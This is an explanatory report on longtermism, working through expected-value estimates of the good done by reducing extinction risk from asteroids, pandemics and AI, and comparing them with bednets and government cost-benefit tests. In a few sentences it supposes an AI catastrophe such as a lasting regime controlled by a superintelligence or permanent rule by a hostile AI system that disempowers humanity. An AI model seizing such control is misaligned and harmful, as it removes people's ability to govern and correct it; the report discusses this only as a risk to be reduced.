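# Longtermism and existential-risk numbers: on which ethical views the conclusion follows

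## What longtermism claims and why risk numbers seem to settle it

Longtermism is the view that in some of the most important decisions we face today, the best option is the one that is best for the far future. The argument for it starts from the idea that we may be early in human history. Recorded history covers about 5,000 years, and the Earth should remain habitable for humans for roughly another billion. If our descendants survive for even a small part of that time, nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come. A decision that changes how their lives go, or whether they live at all, could then matter more for its effects on them than for its effects on people alive now.

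Much of the debate concerns human extinction, because extinction would remove that whole future at once. Some defenders of longtermism hold that the conclusion is close to settled if the future may be vast and the risk of losing it is not negligible. Critics reply that the numbers are wrong, or that the conclusion follows from them only for people who already hold a particular kind of ethical view.

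### The terms

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses this definition in *How to neglect the long term* (2023). He notes that longtermism is a claim about which outcomes or prospects are better, and leaves open what anyone has a duty to do. He also notes that it may be contingent, because it would be false in a world where nobody could influence the distant future, however many people that future held.

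*Strong longtermism* is the view that what matters most about our actions today is their impact on the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) splits it into a claim about value and a claim about duty. The claim about value, *axiological strong longtermism*, is that in the most important decisions facing us, an option can be near-best overall only if it is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. The claim about duty, *deontic strong longtermism*, is that in those decisions we ought to choose an option that meets both conditions. Someone can accept the claim about value without the claim about duty. A parent might agree that funding asteroid detection would do the most good and still think it permissible to spend the money on a child's education.

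Greaves and MacAskill use *far future* to mean everything from some surprisingly distant date onwards, and they suggest a hundred years from the decision. They focus on how a society or a person should spend money when any cause is open to them, and on which career a person should choose. They think it possible, but far from obvious, that the same holds for a much wider range of choices, such as whether to have a child. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, on which the only promising ways to help the far future are a handful of projects, mostly reductions of existential risk.

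All of these claims are about *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3 even though no ticket pays £3. Similarly, an action can have enormous expected value even though it will almost certainly make no difference. Longtermists judge options by the information available at the time, so an action that turns out badly may still have been the best one to take.

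An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) adopts it. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore be an existential catastrophe too, even if it governed a very large population for a very long time.

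The last term is *population axiology*, a theory that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Everyday moral comparisons seldom seem to need one, since we usually imagine the same people existing whatever we choose, but judging extinction does. On the *total view*, an outcome is better when its sum of well-being is greater, so the absence of trillions of good lives is an enormous loss. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity dies out, the people who would have come later never exist, so extinction isn't worse for them.

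### Where the argument came from

Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is best and the total war is worst. Parfit's question was which of the two steps down is the bigger one. He expected most people to pick the step from peace to the first war, and on a count of the dead they would be right. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills only 80 million more. Parfit thought the step between the two wars was very much greater. As Beckstead summarises the passage, the worst part of extinction would be the opportunity cost, a loss of trillions or more potential lives and of everything humanity might still have achieved. (The comparison relies on the surviving 1% managing to rebuild; if they could not, the two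 wars would differ far less.)

Bostrom turned this judgement into a rule of priority in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up progress. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay forfeits a huge number of good lives. But a civilisation of that kind could last for billions of years, and one per cent of a few billion years is tens of millions of years. A single percentage point of existential risk is therefore worse than a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximise the expected sum of well-being, should in practice aim to minimise existential risk. He added that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of this conclusion, so the argument depended on population axiology almost from the start.

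Beckstead's 2013 doctoral dissertation made the case at length and widened it. His thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He reasons that humanity may survive that long, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and that some of the things we could do would shift the trajectory by an amount that is not ridiculously small. If both claims hold, he argues, shaping the trajectory matters most. He counts an improvement of one millionth in the future's expected value as large enough. Reducing extinction risk is one way to get such an improvement, but he also suggests that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do it, if the effect persisted. He set questions of duty aside, called his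 arguments highly speculative and said that he had no great confidence in the thesis, but he wanted people to give it more credence than they did.

Greaves and MacAskill's paper is now the standard statement of strong longtermism. This report takes its definitions from the 2021 version of the working paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad with contributions from supporters and critics. Greaves and MacAskill claim two advances on earlier work. Bostrom had argued from total utilitarianism, while they try to show that strong longtermism follows from a much broader set of moral and empirical views. They also offer an argument for the deontic version, which Beckstead had not attempted.

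### The claim under test

In its strongest form, longtermism is the view that if the future may hold vast numbers of people, and we can change its prospects even slightly, then the far-future effects of our most important decisions outweigh all their other effects.

The second condition needs some defence, because most of what we do seems to leave no predictable trace after a century or two. Greaves and MacAskill agree that effects often fade in this way, but argue that some states of the world, once entered, tend to last. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown about a windy green. Nobody can predict where the ball will be in ten minutes unless it drops into a hole, where it will stay. Extinction is a lasting state of this kind. An action that changes the chance of extinction therefore has effects that last as long as that state does, and we can know this without forecasting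 the details of the next million years.

The rest is multiplication. Suppose that 100 trillion people are still to come if humanity survives, which is the most cautious of the three figures that Greaves and MacAskill consider. Now suppose that some project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred million. Then

$$10^{14} \times 10^{-8} = 10^{6},$$

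and the project is worth as much as saving a million lives. Anyone who thinks the reduction too optimistic can make it a thousand times smaller and still get a thousand lives. This is why risk numbers can seem to settle the question before any moral philosophy has started: the future is so large that almost any non-zero change in its chances appears to be enough.

The multiplication depends on moral assumptions, though, and Beckstead names four behind his own version. Under *Period Independence*, each period's contribution to the value of history depends only on how well that period goes, so a good century adds as much after a thousand good centuries as after ten. Under *Additionality*, a period full of good lives is better than an empty one. Under *Temporal Impartiality*, a period's date doesn't affect its value. Under *Risk Neutrality*, a chance of a good outcome is worth the outcome's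 value multiplied by its probability, so one chance in a hundred million of saving 100 trillion lives is worth as much as saving a million lives for certain. On a view that rejects any of the four, the product may be smaller or may not measure anything that matters.

Several writers have recently defended the claim in close to its strongest form. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, unless an opposite possibility cancels it out. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who defended strong longtermism again in 2026, holds that the expected value of reducing existential risk is clearly infinite, and would be extremely large even if it were not. Greaves and MacAskill are more guarded and list three weak points in the case for the axiological version: the cost-effectiveness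 figures, the worry that we are clueless about long-run effects, and the reliance on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

David Thorstad, a philosopher and one of the editors of the Oxford volume, objects on empirical grounds. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism, he grants that some imaginable futures are extremely valuable. But he argues that longtermists need several strong claims about the world, for instance that existential risk is high now and will soon fall permanently to a very low level, and that they have not given enough evidence for any of them. If the chance of a vast future is small enough, it can offset that future's size, so the size alone does not establish a large expected value.

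Wilkinson cites other critics who object on moral grounds. The philosophers Kieran Setiya and Alice Crary trace longtermism to the idea that the world is better whenever it contains another person with a good enough life. The researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp write that "the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism is, for now, weak". Wilkinson reads all of them as committed to the bold position that longtermism would be false even if the future were larger or we had better means of helping it. He argues that this position has severe theoretical drawbacks and that critics would do better to contest the facts. His reading may be too strong for Cremer and Kemp, whose "for now" seems to refer to the arguments offered so far. The distinction is still useful, because new evidence about risks or remedies can change the minds of critics who contest the facts but not of those who hold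 the bold position.

### Three questions that people run together

Debates about existential risk often conflate three questions: whether extinction risk is high, whether reducing it is worth the money, and whether longtermism is true. Answering one does not answer the others.

Reducing a risk can be well worthwhile even when the risk is low. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in the next hundred years. They still find that paying to detect such asteroids does more expected good than the best near-term charity, at least on the two larger of their three figures for the future population. A high risk can be worth reducing for reasons unrelated to longtermism, since extinction in our lifetimes would kill everyone now alive. Thorstad has argued that a high risk can also count against the longtermist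 case, because if the danger stays high century after century, another catastrophe is likely to follow soon after we survive one.

Longtermism could also be true even if preventing extinction did no good. Greaves and MacAskill allow that on person-affecting views extinction may not be bad in itself, and that preventing it would do harm if future lives would be bad on the whole. They reply that we can also affect how well people live in futures where many people will exist either way. Their example is a lasting regime controlled by an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at almost everything, whose goals we might influence while people are still building it. Setiya and Crary's objection to the idea that extra happy people make the world better therefore challenges the case for preventing extinction, but longtermism as defined above does not depend on that idea.

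### The steps of the test

To find out whether the claim holds on a given ethical view, a reader has to do the following.

1. Calculate the far-future gain by multiplying the expected number of future lives by the reduction in extinction risk that a given sum of money buys, and compare it with what the same sum would do for people in the near future.
2. Run the calculation again for people alive today only, to see how much of the case for reducing the risk survives without longtermism.
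3. Correct the gain for catastrophes that may strike later, and for any lower weight that the view gives to well-being merely because it comes later.
4. Decide how probable the very largest futures are, since they can supply nearly all of the expected value.
5. Establish whether, on the view's population axiology, the absence of future people is a loss.
6. Ask whether better lives for future people can outweigh benefits to present people, given that our choices also change which future people will exist.
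7. Choose a rule for tiny probabilities and for risk, because expected value is only one of the rules on offer.
8. Ask whether the view requires us to do what is best, or leaves room for other duties and for our own projects.
9. Decide how to act when unsure which ethical view is right.

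## Calculating the value of preventing extinction on the total view

Greaves and MacAskill calculate the value of preventing extinction using the total view, which counts the good lives that extinction would prevent as a loss. Their calculation has three inputs: how many people are still to come, how much a given sum of money lowers the risk of extinction, and how much good the same sum could do in the near future. They assume that future lives will on average be well worth living, and they treat one extra future life as equal to one life saved today.

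### Counting future lives

The number of future lives is humanity's remaining lifespan multiplied by the number of people who live in each century. Nobody knows either figure, so Greaves and MacAskill start from benchmarks. *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards for more than 200,000 years, and from that record Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that we could expect at least another 87,000 years if natural causes were the only threat. The average mammalian species lasts between half a million and six million years. Humans have spread more widely than most species and have technology that no other species had, so they may last much longer, although technology also creates new ways to go extinct. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and most estimates of how many people the Earth can support in the long run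 are above 5 billion.

The number of future people could be far larger if humans settle space or build conscious digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill count such minds as people because leading theories of mind allow consciousness without biology and because digital beings could plausibly matter as much as we do. They take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
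|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammalian species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

To get a single number from this table, a reader has to give each scenario a probability and take the mean. The mean can be far from the median, the figure that the true number is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose someone starts out certain of the top row, a million years at ten billion lives per century. If she then gives a 50% chance to nobody living after us, her expected number only halves. If she instead gives a 1% chance to a future with a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, her expected number rises about a hundredfold, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶,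 while her median stays the same.

The largest scenario that someone takes seriously therefore supplies nearly all of the total. A 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives by itself, and it makes almost no difference how the remaining 99.99% divides among the smaller futures. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They also see why a reader might distrust a case that depends on tiny credences in speculative futures, so they run every calculation on three estimates:

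- The main estimate is 10²⁴ lives. A 0.1% credence in the Solar System scenario without digital life is enough to produce it.
- The low estimate is 10¹⁸ lives, which needs a credence of only one in a billion in that same scenario.
- The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴ lives, with no credence at all in space settlement or digital minds.

Even the restricted estimate doesn't require confidence that humanity will last a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century. But all three estimates are too high if each later century also carries a substantial risk of extinction.

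### The benchmark and the break-even rule

Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for near-future spending is the distribution of insecticide-treated bednets to prevent malaria. At about $4,000 per life saved, each $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. They treat this as a rough ceiling on the good that money can do in the near future. They also assume that nets would stay equally cost-effective even if a society spent very large sums on them, which favours nets. The ceiling is less secure, since they concede that some more speculative project might do more good than nets in the short run, and they leave out work on farmed animal suffering because it would require comparisons between species.

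Let *N* be the expected number of future lives, and let *r* be the fall in the probability of extinction that $100 buys. The far-future gain is *N* times *r*, so preventing extinction does more good than nets when

$$r > \frac{0.025}{N}.$$

With 10¹⁴ future lives, the threshold is a reduction in extinction probability of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. It falls to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ with 10¹⁸ lives and to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ with 10²⁴. A billion dollars spent on nets would save 250,000 lives. To match that on the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, a billion-dollar programme would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 400 million.

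The rule uses the absolute fall in probability, which is easy to confuse with the relative fall. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% and a programme removes 1% of that risk, the probability falls by 0.001 percentage points. Treating the 1% as a full percentage point overstates the benefit by a factor of 1,000.

### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

Asteroid detection has the best evidence of the three cases that Greaves and MacAskill work through. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996 and had spent $71 million on it by 2012. By then the survey had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and all of those above ten kilometres in 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by an asteroid above ten kilometres would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with warning we could cut that chance by a twentieth, by deflecting the asteroid or preparing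 bunkers and food stores. On these figures, each $100 spent lowered extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ on average.

That is the return on money already spent. The large asteroids that the survey may have missed account for the 1-in-150-million risk mentioned earlier, and finding them with near-certainty would cost up to $1.2 billion more. The whole programme would then lower the risk by

$$\frac{1}{150{,}000{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-12},$$

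which comes to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per $100.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from estimates by the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods and got figures between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 50 for the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century. Greaves and MacAskill drop the method that gives the highest risk and average the other two to get 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove 1% of this risk, so each $100 would lower it by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶.

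The AI case covers any catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, including the kind of lasting regime described earlier. They put the risk at 0.1% over the coming century, well below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert judgement. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. This gives an absolute reduction in risk of 0.001%, or 10⁻¹² per $100.

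Multiplying each reduction by each of the three population estimates gives the expected number of lives per $100, compared with 0.025 for nets.

| Spending | Fall in risk per $100 | 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁸ lives | 10¹⁴ lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, average to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
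| Pandemic preparedness | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With 10¹⁸ lives or more, every intervention in the table does more good than nets, and with 10²⁴ the margins are enormous. With 10¹⁴ lives, further asteroid detection does almost a thousand times less good than nets and pandemic preparedness does slightly less, but AI safety still does 4,000 times as much. That is enough for Greaves and MacAskill's claim, which is about the best available option and so needs only one intervention to beat nets.

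AI safety comes out 5,500 times more cost-effective than pandemic preparedness, even though the same 10¹⁴ people are at stake. The whole gap is the product of two assumptions. The larger factor is the cost of removing 1% of the risk, which is assumed to be $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. The risk from AI is also assumed to be 22 times higher.

### How far to trust the inputs

The price of reducing AI risk is the least supported number in the calculation. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide estimates of this kind, and the figure they use, that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, is their own judgement. The figure also has to be net of any harm from safety work that backfires. Their estimate does leave a lot of room for error. On the restricted estimate, with the risk still at 0.1%, AI safety would beat nets as long as $1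 billion removed more than one part in 400,000 of the risk. But nobody has measured this quantity, and being unable to imagine a value below that threshold is a weak reason for ruling one out.

The pandemic figures come from published work, but a small change in the risk estimate can reverse the comparison with nets. On the restricted estimate, preparedness breaks even with nets at a risk of 1 in 16,000, and the estimate used is 1 in 22,000. The two ends of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range give anything from 0.0007 to 8 lives per $100. The result also depends on the averaging method. Greaves and MacAskill use the geometric mean, the square root of the product of two estimates, because the ordinary mean largely follows the higher one. For estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000 and the ordinary mean is about 1 in 200. An expected-value calculation would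 normally use the ordinary mean, as it did when counting future lives, so their choice here weakens the case for their own conclusion. They add that $250 billion is at the extreme upper end of the expected cost, and that the money would be spent on general healthcare rather than on the measures most likely to prevent extinction.

The asteroid case shows that a project's average return can be a poor guide to the value of further spending. Up to 2012 the Spaceguard Survey did twice as much good per dollar as nets, even with only 10¹⁴ future lives. A donor who took that as the value of the next $100 would overestimate it by a factor of about 1,800, because the survey had already found most of the dangerous asteroids. The same may happen with any project that starts with its cheapest opportunities. If the good ones run out after a few billion dollars, the calculation justifies spending those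 few billion but does not justify a much larger programme. This is one way to understand the gap that Greaves and Tarsney see between minimal and expansive longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

Dividing a billion-dollar programme into units of $100 also assumes that a small donor achieves a proportional share of the programme's effect. If a project does nothing until it reaches a certain size, a small gift may achieve almost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns are much more likely, since funders tend to pay for the most promising work first. They also point out that several organisations working on these risks accept small donations.

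To show that their conclusion could fail, they construct a case in which it does. Suppose that there are only 10¹⁴ future lives, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 is worth

$$10^{14} \times \frac{10^{-5} \times 10^{-5}}{10^{7}} = 0.001$$

lives, a twenty-fifth of what nets achieve. They regard this combination as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that the point is contentious. It does take all three pessimistic inputs to get there. If the number of future lives rises to 10¹⁸, the answer becomes 10 lives per $100. Raising the risk to 0.1% gives 0.1 lives, and letting $1 billion remove 1% of the risk gives one life, so either of those changes is also enough to beat nets. Still, two of the three inputs are not outlandish. The population figure is their own restricted estimate, and no evidence excludes the low figure for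 what money can do. The assumed risk is the input that looks hardest to defend, given what forecasters have said since.

Greaves and MacAskill also reply to the objection that every known project fails. A society could fund research into which projects would work, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. Either could do more good than bed nets if a good opportunity is likely to turn up and whoever holds the money later is likely to use it well. A critic would then have to show both that no worthwhile project exists now and that further research is nearly certain not to find one. However, this reply depends on how later donors and governments will behave, which may be no easier to predict than whether current projects will work.

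### What newer figures change

The cost of saving a life through nets has risen. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, gives an average of $5,500 per life for the grants the charity evaluator directed to nets in 2022–2024. At that price $100 saves 0.018 lives, the same as pandemic preparedness on the restricted estimate before rounding, so pandemic preparedness now ties with nets instead of narrowly losing to them. But nets no longer save the most lives per dollar, because GiveWell puts malaria medicine at $4,000 per life and vitamin A supplements at $3,500. Pandemic preparedness still loses to vitamin A, which saves 0.029 lives per $100. These changes matter little to the AI case, which stands at 100 lives per $100.

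The newer estimates of AI risk make a larger difference. If $1 billion still removes 1% of the risk, then on the restricted estimate, spending on AI safety is worth 1,000 lives per $100 for each percentage point of risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. At a risk of 5%, the spending would be worth 5,000 lives per $100, fifty times the figure in the table.

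Not everyone accepts the survey as a measure of risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to him to presuppose an existential threat. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different questions got similar answers. This only partly meets the objection, since all four mentioned extinction and a shared bias would affect them all. But one of them used a fairly neutral format, asking people to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for extremely bad outcomes was still 5%.

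Who answers can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. A single person's estimate is weaker evidence still. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported one such estimate from an employee of the AI company Anthropic, covering only the next decade.

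Forecasters with a record of accurate short-term predictions, known as superforecasters, give much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament, as Grace and colleagues report, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while AI experts gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives 1% for superforecasters and 6% for domain experts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community answer to Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was also 1% in January 2025, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. (A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction will not be around to receive the credit, so the incentive to get this question right is odd.)

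The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Even the sceptics' figure is slightly above the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, so with their other inputs it gives 120 lives per $100. The sceptics' figure is also more than a hundred times the risk in Greaves and MacAskill's failing example.

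Between May and June 2026, the most recent expert panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The panel's median for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures can't go straight into the break-even rule, because a catastrophe on that scale could leave billions of survivors. If, purely for illustration, one in ten such catastrophes ended in extinction, the risk of extinction would be between 0.2% and 1%, and AI safety would be worth between 200 and 1,000 lives per $100.

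People who disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about AI risk can therefore agree that AI safety does more good than nets, provided they accept the assumption about what $1 billion achieves. That assumption depends partly on how much others already spend. In 2020, the year of the spending figure that Greaves and MacAskill cite, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. Suppose, as a rough rule, that if annual spending were ten times higher, each further $100 would have a tenth of the effect. With 10¹⁴ future lives and a risk of 0.1%, further spending on AI safety would then do more good than nets until annual spending reached about $120 billion. But if $1 billion would have removed only 0.001% of the risk in 2020, instead of 1%, that threshold would be about $120 million.

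## Checking what present lives alone would justify

Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, so we can repeat the calculation and count only the eight billion people alive today.

### Eight billion lives instead of 100 trillion

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻⁵. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that spending saves

$$8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-5} = 80{,}000$$

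present lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, about three times as many. So at a risk of 0.1%, someone who cares only about people alive today should buy nets. If the risk is 1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the figure rises to 0.08 lives per $100. AI safety then beats nets with no appeal to future people at all.

To match malaria nets, $1 billion has to save 250,000 present lives, which requires an absolute reduction in risk of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, the initial risk must be at least 0.31%. Several estimates from the previous section are close to that threshold.

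| Risk estimate | Present lives per $100 | Lives per $100 with 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's assumption) | 0.008 | 100 |
| 0.12% (sceptics about AI risk) | 0.01 | 120 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.03 | 380 |
| 5% (AI researchers, lower median) | 0.4 | 5,000 |
| 20% (worried participants) | 1.6 | 20,000 |

If only present lives count, the sceptics and the worried participants no longer agree. The sceptics should buy nets, the worried participants should fund AI safety, and the superforecasters' estimates narrowly favour AI safety. Someone who puts the risk at 5% therefore has a strong case for acting on it, but the 5% is not evidence for longtermism, because present lives already justify the spending.

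The middle column is probably too generous. Some of these estimates, including Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%, cover catastrophes that would leave most people alive, such as permanent rule by a hostile AI system. The timing of the risk also matters. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an early estimate of this kind, Lewis (2018) assumed a world of 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis also assumed a 1% extinction risk, spread evenly over the century. On those figures, the average person alive today will live through only about a third of the century, so only about a third of the risk falls on present people. This raises the break-even risk from 0.31% to nearly 1%. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise it further, since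 malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years to lose.

Many of the people most worried about AI expect the danger to come in the next decade or two, in which case the correction for timing is small. Lewis still thought that fairly small reductions in the chance of extinction could be highly cost-effective.

### The test that governments use

Bednets are a demanding comparison, because few things save lives so cheaply. Rich countries routinely spend far more than $4,000 to save one of their own citizens. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more US spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter at all.

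Their risk estimates come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years, Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%,$$

or about 1.85% per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, out of a world population below nine billion. After allowing for Americans who will die of other causes first, they put the average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

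They propose a ten-year programme costing less than $400 billion. It includes vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation.

US agencies price those lives using the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If people pay $700 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. At that figure, the lowest the Department of Transportation uses, the programme is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits at 7% a year. The programme is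 still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion, more than the programme costs.

The weak point is the assumption that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This restates the estimate more vividly but adds no evidence for it. On their most cautious assumptions, if the true reduction were 0.07 points, the benefits to present Americans would be worth less than the programme's cost. But those assumptions are very cautious. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, a reduction of 0.025 points would cover the cost, counting everyone who benefits.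 Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points, which on these less cautious assumptions would produce benefits worth more than twenty times the cost.

The case for the pandemic measures, which make up most of the budget, can also be made without forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the yearly chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. Pandemics on that scale have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to remove a fifth of the existing risk to achieve this.

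None of this shows that the programme would be a good buy for a donor. If it prevents 0.1 percentage points of risk from an event that kills five billion people, it saves five million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or one life per $80,000. Nets do that for about a twentieth of the price. Even at 0.5 points, nets win by a factor of four. So the same programme can be a bargain by the standards of the US government and a poor choice for a philanthropist who counts only present lives. (The AI safety part costs at most $10 billion of the total and might do much better than the average.)

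In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones models a representative person who divides income between consumption and lowering a one-off risk of extinction from AI, giving no weight to future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would get halfway to that limit. With a 1% risk, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% for a 0.5% risk and to zero for a 0.1% risk, where the safety gained from even the first dollar is worth less than the consumption given up. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was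 zero in a third of them.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies value preventing extinction as the sum of the individual lives at stake, as Jones assumes. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion on deflecting asteroids, by Chevalier's generous estimate, and has lowered the ten-year chance of a strike that would kill its population by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. This comes to $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones's calculation would suggest. Voters may find extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may be poor at judging tiny probabilities. Governments also have a reason to leave the spending to others, since a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else for free. These are good reasons to doubt that governments will spend what Jones recommends, but weaker reasons to think that the spending would be a mistake.

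### The role Shulman and Thornley leave for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley object that longtermism would justify too much as a guide to government policy, though they do not argue that it is false. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, then a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth almost any sacrifice by present people. A government that acted on this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that carry only a slight danger, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long.

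They think little would be lost by settling for cost-benefit analysis, because the best ways of reducing existential risk already pass that test and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an engineered pathogen spreading, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only a further quarter of a point.

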